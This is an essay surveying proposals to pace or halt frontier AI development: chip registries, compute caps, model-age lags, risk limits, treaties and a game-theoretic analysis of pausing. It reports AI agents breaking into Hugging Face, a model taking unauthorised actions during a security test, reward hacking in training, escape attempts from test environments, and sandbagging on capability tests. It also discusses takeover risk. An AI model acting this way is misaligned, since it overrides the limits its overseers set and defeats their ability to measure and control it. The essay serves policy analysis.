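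Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in their strategic value. Most of the 31 to 38 countries that pursued or considered a nuclear weapons programme abandoned it, although many people in the 1940s thought the spread of the bomb was inevitable. Historians find it easier to study weapons that exist than ones nobody built, so restraint is probably more common than it looks. However, some abandoned projects would never have worked, so abandoning them isn't evidence of restraint.

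### Readiness

Readiness for a later AI slowdown could include a chip registry, verification methods, legal powers, skilled evaluators and rehearsed procedures. Governments would pay for most of it.

A chip registry would record where each advanced chip is and who controls it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a similar scheme, requiring sellers to identify their customers, to enforce its existing export rules and learn how buyers get around them. A registry can start with new chips and still cover most of the world's computing capacity fairly soon. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips less than two years old will make up about 85% of the total, and chips less than three years old about 94%. But the registry would have to start two years before it is needed, and it would not include smuggled chips.

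Verification means checking what the registered chips are doing. According to Mowshowitz, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found that another party with enough information about a computation can reproduce a model's internal calculations bit for bit. An inspector could therefore ask a data centre to log its work, rerun a few randomly chosen entries on trusted chips and compare the results. This would show whether the company did the work it declared in those entries, but not whether it had other chips elsewhere, so inspectors would still need the registry.

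Legal powers matter because passing a law can take years, whereas the 2018 export law allowed a new rule to start within days. Rehearsal also matters. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. With an agreed contact at each company, OpenAI might have made that link within hours.

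The earlier example, with its invented figures, shows how to value preparation. The government could use a licensing system for 100 units if at least six months remained, and otherwise needed a forced shutdown for 1,000. Suppose preparation cuts the time the licensing system needs from six months to one. Preparation then saves 900 units whenever a real threat comes to light with between one and six months left. If the threat has a 10% chance of being real, and a real threat has a 30% chance of coming to light in that window, preparation is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 900 = 27 units to a government that would otherwise just wait.

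### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies publicly asked for this kind of preparation. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting models. The signatories write that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

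An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Support varied by company. Mowshowitz reproduces an early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, 1.9% of Google DeepMind's and hardly anyone from xAI.

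The statement was easy to sign because it asks only for preparation. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". Some people criticised the statement for not going further. Nate Soares of MIRI called it progress but accused it of soft-pedalling. He saw little use in security measures or oversight once AI is improving itself, and wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that many people would not have signed if the statement had included the word "stop".

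Scott, criticizing the statement from the left, says it leaves open who decides when development must slow, what would trigger a slowdown, and what prevents the largest companies from shaping rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. These are fair questions, and they are unanswered because of the same vagueness that attracted so many signatures. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists further complaints, including that the statement is naive about China and that an industry shouldn't need Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The last complaint is partly right, since Altman says the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to pause its own training. But a company loses much less from a short pause after an accident than from slowing down for many months while its rivals continue.

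The political response has been mixed. Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman, endorsed the request in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for mandatory rules. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that the request would persuade a government so reluctant to give international bodies control over military technology. Axios points to the money at stake, since about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to copy.

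### Radical optionality and the Off Switch

Preparation appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, assume that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks. They also assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that nobody knows how or when, that it will eventually need some governance, and that capable institutions take a long time to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well. Preparing means reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, information sharing with allies, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, government testing of models before release, and better security for model weights.

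Winter and Bullock expect these measures to burden companies very little and to be paid for mainly by taxpayers. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for mandatory testing. Scott points out that expensive testing and reporting can exclude universities and small developers while the largest companies absorb the cost. Winter and Bullock also write that if governments take the prospect of such AI seriously, virtually anything that slightly improves the outcome will be worth its cost. But the same reasoning would also justify the strict early regulation they reject, if it improved the odds at all.

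MIRI's technical governance team is far more pessimistic. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. The team wants the world to eventually use it for a global halt that could last decades, and MIRI researchers have since drafted a treaty for such a halt. But the team argues that even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want the Off Switch, because being able to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism and instability between countries.

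The agenda compares this plan with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the American government races to control AI development worldwide. Under Light-Touch, governments keep today's limited regulation. Under a Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back AI by threatening to disrupt one another's projects. The team rates the risks of each as follows, where lock-in means a lasting, harmful order such as a stable global dictatorship.

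| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The people who made these ratings favour the first option, and they assumed that the world would use the Off Switch once it existed. If nobody used it, most of the risk would remain. The team concedes that its plan is difficult to implement, slows the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy, and it doesn't claim that the risk of lock-in is low.

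### Abuse and premature use

A government that can stop dangerous research can also stop a company it dislikes, or favour one that supports it. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration restricted frontier models and released them selectively, with few published rules. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. The White House finalised a framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the government's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently told to report informally to a White House office.

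None of this shows that officials acted for bad reasons, but outsiders have no good way to check. The administration did all this with export law and informal pressure, which also weakens the idea that a government needs an Off Switch to have power over AI. Clear rules written in advance might restrain officials more than the present arrangements do. Legislators could publish the conditions for a halt, let companies appeal to a court, and make emergency powers expire unless the legislature renews them. They could also keep the power to observe separate from the power to stop, since a registry can show where chips are without being able to switch them off. Some of these safeguards take time. A three-week court review would be manageable with six months left, but far too slow with two weeks left.

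Officials might also use a new power in good faith but too soon, and the expected harm depends on what they have prepared. In the invented example, preparation was worth 27 units. If having the licensing system ready creates a 5% chance that officials impose it needlessly, the expected loss is 5 units, so preparation is still worthwhile. If preparation also makes a forced shutdown easy, and creates a 5% chance of a needless one, that risk alone adds an expected loss of 50 units, and the government would have done better not to prepare. This favours making limited measures quick to use and keeping a full shutdown difficult to order, although a government that did so would regret it if it discovered a real threat with only days left to act.

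## Measures with months left: pauses, compute quotas and limits on AI-run research

When only months remain, a government can't wait for chip controls or liability law to take effect, but it can still give orders to the few companies that train frontier models. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues spent about a week working out how the US government might do this. They proposed a pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a limit on monthly risk. They suggested starting with the pause because it is the simplest, then moving to rules that work better but are harder to run. None of the four options needs another country's consent, unlike the group's earlier plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

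### A pause that keeps customers served

A pause can leave existing chatbots and coding agents available to the public. In the simplest version, the government requires companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. Nobody can then train a stronger model, even for a company's internal use.

Auditors would need about as much access as a trusted employee to confirm that the work is for customers. A company might have an outside firm use its models to produce training data, then buy the data back. It might also keep records of customers' work and train on them after the pause. Lifland and colleagues would ban both practices. They think harsh penalties and protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the ban, though they would prefer auditors. Even then, a company could stockpile training data, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper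 ways to run models.

A pause delays the danger by less than its own length because computing capacity keeps growing in the meantime. If a six-month pause stopped all progress in algorithms, capacity would still grow 1.6-fold at the growth rate used earlier. Once companies could train again, that extra capacity would be worth almost three months of normal progress, so the lasting delay would be roughly three months, or a little over. Lifland and colleagues treat the pause as a stopgap, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away to set up a better rule first.

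### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The second proposal lets some training continue. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

The safety share is hard to enforce because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and companies know far more about their own work than a regulator does. Lifland and colleagues would avoid this problem by having auditors check only that a company publishes the code and results. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then bear the full cost and give its competitors the findings. But a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant. Lifland and colleagues therefore suggest starting at about 5%, allowing exceptions for code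 that would reveal a model's architecture, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

The government would adjust the shares based on how fast models improve, so companies would also have a reason to make their models underperform on tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could catch this by training a model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by having AIs audit the company's research.

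In November, two members of the same group, Larsen and Dean (2026), turned the idea into a direct limit on capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress they expect from self-improving AI, by a year. They doubt that a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

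A percentage cap also loosens as companies acquire more chips. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company without a cap, capabilities research takes 64% of compute. A 15% cap would cut that more than fourfold, but if the company's total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, capabilities research will be using as much compute as it did before the cap in about 18 months. A limit fixed in absolute terms, such as 10% of a company's compute spending at the end of 2026, would not loosen in this way.

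To show that it is keeping to the cap, each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it ran and which model or data it used. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then separate capabilities research from other work, and the company might publish the totals every two weeks. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the other work, and an outside auditor would check the whole disclosure.

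Dean and Larsen (2026) admit on the proposal's website that this basic system wouldn't withstand determined cheating. A company could misclassify its research or run it on outside compute that it doesn't declare. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% over the limit.

### Older models for AI research

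A government could instead limit how much each AI model helps to build the next, without restricting compute. Lifland and colleagues tentatively favor letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could use new models at once, so the public would see them before the company's researchers could use them in their work. The rule would also delay a misaligned model's first chance to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

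In the first section's toy calculation, where research speed depends only on the best model in use, a nine-month lag lengthens each doubling of strength from 183 days to about 327. After three doublings, progress is about 14 months behind. This probably overstates the delay, because human researchers and new chips would keep progress going without help from recent models.

In Lifland and colleagues' modelling, the lag rule allows faster progress than compute shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. The lag has its largest effect if self-improvement is rapid, so people who doubt that it will be should expect little burden from the rule. That might make the rule easier to pass.

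Auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but they would tempt companies to relabel capabilities research to qualify. The government could close this loophole by allowing safety research only within the published safety share.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider a compute cap about as good as a lag, or slightly better. A cap slows research at once, whereas a lag has more of its effect later, so they would ideally use both.

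### A limit on monthly risk

Compute and model age matter only because they affect risk, so Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer to limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe in the coming months. The company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a legal maximum.

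Their example covers the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. They assume that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this comes to a risk limit of roughly 1% per company per month.

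A fixed monthly risk limit allows more total risk the longer the takeoff period lasts. If three companies each run a 1% risk each month for 17 months, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.99⁵¹, or 60%, so the total risk is 40%. If the rule stretches the period to 30 months, the same limit allows a total risk of 60%. A regulator who wanted to hold the total at 40% would have to lower the monthly limit as development slowed.

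Even 1% is far above the risk other industries accept. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The proposed limit is about 14,000 times higher per hour, for an outcome that could include human extinction. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that 1% is high, but think even that might be extremely hard to achieve.

A risk limit is attractive because a company can meet it without slowing all its work. It could withdraw a model it caught misbehaving, or choose a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. However, the limit depends on the judgement of assessors, and companies will press them for lower risk estimates. A government could also use a harsh assessment to punish a company it dislikes, which would be harder under a compute rule that treats every company alike.

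By November the AI Futures Project was arguing against relying on this kind of rule for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writes that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to make disputed judgements under heavy commercial pressure, and dangerous work might continue with official approval. A rule that only blocks unsafe deployments also ignores the chance that someone steals a model, or the methods behind it, before deployment. Westover prefers blunter rules as a stopgap, such as a six-month lag or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research.

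These objections are convincing while the science of risk assessment remains immature. They are a weaker argument against ever setting a risk limit, since auditors can only learn to assess risk by trying.

### Starting without preparation

Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could already require companies to slow down, even with little time to set up the rules. A pause is the easiest option to impose because inspectors need to check only whether the compute is serving customers. Some other measures may need Congress to act, for example by creating an agency that can compel audits.

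Preparation would let the government use a less blunt rule. If the emergency comes before auditors are in place and the government sends all compute to customers, it also stops the safety research that the delay was meant to allow. That research can continue if companies have already tested reserving a published share of compute for it. Lifland and colleagues therefore want pilots now, starting with a safety minimum of 5–20% of compute. They also want officials to vet auditors and decide what the auditors may see. They are confident that aggressive slowing would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering, but disagree about whether to begin before then.

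### The pauses of summer 2026

Frontier companies have already paused some training, mostly because of accidents. In August OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then revealed it had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. That pause followed two incidents. In one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic, the model kept treating its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it had reached the live internet.

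OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blame reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The model may learn to cheat instead of doing the task. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and triggers an automatic pause if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment.

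Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Such criteria make a pause more useful because they require teams to make progress during it.

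Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. He thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

In September Amodei set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its competitors. The second step is harder because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

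The follow-up essay of 30 November made parts of this plan company policy. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security progress is unsatisfactory. Amodei says no actual or suspected incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety projects. The delay also helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

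The essay also announced Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before a new model may help build later ones. Amodei wants a law that would impose the 60-to-90-day version and let a qualified agency extend it substantially. The law would also require risk assessments and testing, and would let the government block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk.

Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will start a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds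 up the field.

### How six weeks shrinks to days

Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days, because research continues during the delay.

Suppose the run would have taken four months, or 122 days. At the yearly rates of improvement given earlier (threefold for algorithms and 2.6-fold for computing capacity), the same share of the company's chips can do about 27% more useful training per day after a six-week delay. The delayed run then needs only 96 days to match the original, so the company gets its new model 16 days late instead of 42.

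Most of those 16 days also don't count as delay, because this model isn't yet the dangerous one. It delays the dangerous one only because researchers can't use it in the meantime. If it would have made research 15% faster, working without it for 16 days would lose about 2.4 days of progress. If it would have doubled the speed of research, the loss would be the full 16 days. The delay therefore depends heavily on how much better the new model is than the one researchers already have.

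Moving 100 skilled people away from capabilities work may slow research as well, and an estimate of the training delay alone would not include that effect. The delay may also be worthwhile for security, since a model will be harder to steal from a company that has fixed 18,000 security problems.

The 14-day waiting period has drawn sharper criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and that nothing improves during each wait. Even then, Anthropic's rule gains only 84 days (6 × 14), and Gould and Bostock estimate 37. Amodei describes the period as a small first step and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

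### Revenue and momentum

A company that delays a training run keeps its existing customers, so it mainly gives up growth. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If a new model would raise that by a fifth, holding it back for six weeks would cost about $1.5 billion. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the November essay, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, although share prices move for many reasons.

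Compute rules might even raise an AI company's revenue at first. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute that serves customers grows from 19% to 51%, so the company could sell much more of its existing models' work, though probably at lower prices. The loss would come later, when customers lacked the better models that the forgone research would have produced. A regulator also has to decide whether to take extra compute for safety from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice in detail.

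Some critics fear that investment in AI would not recover from a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment, that investors frighten easily, and that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), finds this implausible over the long run, because people are unlikely to forget about such a promising technology. Both could be partly right, since a pause might cause a crash that lasts several years without ending AI development. People who want many years of delay would welcome such a crash, but it would be a serious drawback for those who want six months.

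In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and later resume from a worse position, but he is more open to pacing. He complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, so supporters can promise benefits that might never come and opponents can attack measures that nobody wants. The compute caps and model lags partly answer this complaint because they specify numbers, but their loopholes still need to be addressed.

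### Proving that a pause is real

Outsiders can't easily tell a deliberate delay from a normal gap between training runs. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that the claim was so public that an employee would expose it if it were false. That is some protection, but regular audits of the company's compute use would be much stronger evidence.

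A law creates further problems of definition. On 8 December 2026, a California state senator introduced SB 27, a bill that combines a compute cap with a lag on models used for AI research, both starting in April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and think, quite optimistically, that it might gain about a year. But they worry because both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms improve quickly, so a new model just below that threshold may be better than a larger one that is several months old. A company could therefore obey the rule and lose little speed. The company might also let a start-up do the restricted research and then use the results.

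Independent checks on the compute reports wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day, but the bill leaves that percentage blank. If legislators set it very low, one continuing violation would cost a company at most $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is less than 0.6% of $65 billion, so a large company might pay the fines rather than comply.

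Some people object to licensing and testing altogether. The investor David Sacks mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn rightly replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But few of them change as quickly as AI, and the delay from a three-month inspection matters much more when products become outdated within a year.

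### Stopping alone

Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. The only measure Anthropic has adopted on its own is the 14-day wait. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends this with rough odds, arguing that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and only 60% when a competitor does, Anthropic would make everyone less safe by stopping alone.

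That calculation leaves out the chance that a company's decision to stop persuades others to slow down. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the odds to 95%. Stopping alone is then the better choice if it has more than a 57% chance of bringing one about. If competitors are nearly as careful as the company, with odds of 75% instead of 60%, the threshold falls to 25%. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much less careful the competitors are, which a company's leaders are poorly placed to judge impartially.

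### The American lead over China

A national rule removes competition between American companies but not between countries. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead in raw capabilities at 4–8 months. They estimate that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers would no longer have better American models and methods to copy. A US government determined to stay ahead can therefore gain at most about a year by acting alone. If China came close, the United States could speed up again.

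Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can give up some of its lead over China for safety and security work because it has about nine times as much AI compute. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, but research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. The United States could therefore match China's pace later with a fraction of its compute. This argument depends on export controls, which smuggling has already weakened, and on China not pooling its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

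Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow AI development much overall. By October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. The United States also gains nothing from being six months ahead if China can steal the finished model. A slowdown that gave companies time to protect their models could leave the United States with a longer lead over China than a race would.

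## Halting development between states: treaties and force

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland and colleagues expect it to take about a year. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A government that wants a longer delay has to stop its rivals as well, by agreement or by force.

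### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, where each would have a veto, and other countries would join. Leaders might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and governments had strong controls on misuse.

The treaty would ban using a total of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit.

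Inspectors can enforce this only if they know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone cheating with a cluster that small would progress slowly.

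At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models, which would stay legal, or training new ones. They would need constant physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

The treaty would also ban research that makes frontier models more capable or helps people evade the inspectors. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Monitored training runs could use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be a sign of banned research.

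Countries that refused to join the treaty would face export controls and sanctions. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt the project by other means, including force.

### What waiting does to each step

| Step | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|
| Limiting training | Better algorithms let developers train stronger models within the same limit |
| Gathering chips | Inspectors have more chips to find, and states may build secret data centres |
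| Checking how chips are used | Devices for this improve, but inspectors may also have to control the running of models |
| Restricting research | Researchers publish more methods, and AI models may do the banned research themselves |
| Enforcement | More countries may have the chips and skills to continue alone |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers can match DeepSeek-R1 within the 10²⁴ limit about 15 months after its release. Governments would have to cut the allowance of 16 unmonitored chips to one within about two and a half years to keep cheating equally slow. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

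Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A country could break the treaty quickly because the chips would still exist. Dismantling them and their supply chain might give the world a decade or more of warning, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

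Negotiation takes time as well. The United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of intermittent talks to agree on START, their 1991 treaty to cut nuclear weapons. Frightened governments might work much faster, but they would have to agree on inspections before either side could trust a treaty.

### Plan A: slowing down without stopping

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a story in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

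The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, which each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, reports the team's estimate that 98.5% of existing chips could be found. Companies keep training models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment inside secure data centres.

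MIRI's treaty would ban frontier research, whereas Plan A would make companies publish it so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices and rivals could catch up. Publication would help safety researchers, but it would also give better methods to anyone with hidden chips. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that a covert project couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

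The monitoring would be cheap. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would perhaps add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. But the system would take one to two years to get ready. If work on the hardware began in December 2026, it would be finished at best a year before the end of 2028, which was Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that beats top experts is July 2027. If such AI arrives then, the hardware will come too late unless governments first impose a cruder pause.

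### Would the two countries agree?

The story assumes that the United States acts wisely while other countries follow their own interests. According to Astral Codex Ten, China might accept because it shares some of the same fears and because an enforced tie would suit a country that is losing the race.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that Washington would refuse the terms that would attract China. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The objection is strong because better inspections can't settle who should be ahead. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. Each side could see and destroy the other's chips, but nobody has worked out how they would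 agree on when to raise the ceiling.

The planners aren't confident either. They put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and invite China to do the same. That would gain some time and give the two governments tested rules to negotiate over.

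### The danger of a broken deal

Plan A lets countries keep building data centres. If the deal collapsed, they would resume the race with far more compute than they had before the deal. At the current growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, capacity would grow about tenfold in two and a half years and more than a hundredfold in five.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the original race was. If that race was almost certain to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra chips could make the world much less safe than if nobody had slowed down.

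The planners propose "mutually assured compute destruction". Either each country's new chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running, or each country would build its new data centres abroad, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If either side broke the deal, both would lose the new compute, ideally without anyone dying. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends this emphasis, arguing that a broken deal is a bigger danger than a covert project.

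Arms agreements don't always last. New START, a later US–Russian nuclear treaty, expired in 2026, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after about three years. A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 40% chance of failing within ten years. Astral Codex Ten therefore recommends finishing the important work within a decade or two. Hidden chips are another reason to move quickly. The planners calculate that a country training on the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But a later search could leave more chips missing, even at the same percentage. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold before the search begins, the number in that 1.5% will also grow 2.6-fold.

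### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a game between two states to examine the common view that a moratorium is hopeless because each country gains by racing whatever its rival does. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both lose *C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, and does so safely.

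Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/*σ*, where *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. If its rival pauses, a state does best by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause only when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to a few cases. Unless otherwise noted, the states are equally matched, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *σ* is 0.1.

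| Case | Smallest *C* at which a state matches a rival's pause | Smallest *C* at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 80% chance of winning | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| The leader's rival | 3.1 | 14.8 |

Equal rivals will both race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. They will both pause if they think this ratio, *C*, is above 8.9. In between, each does best by copying the other, as in Grace's game. Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Safe Harmony and Trust, respectively. They also find a fourth, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and its rival races. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, this happens only when *C* is between about 2.9 and 3.1.

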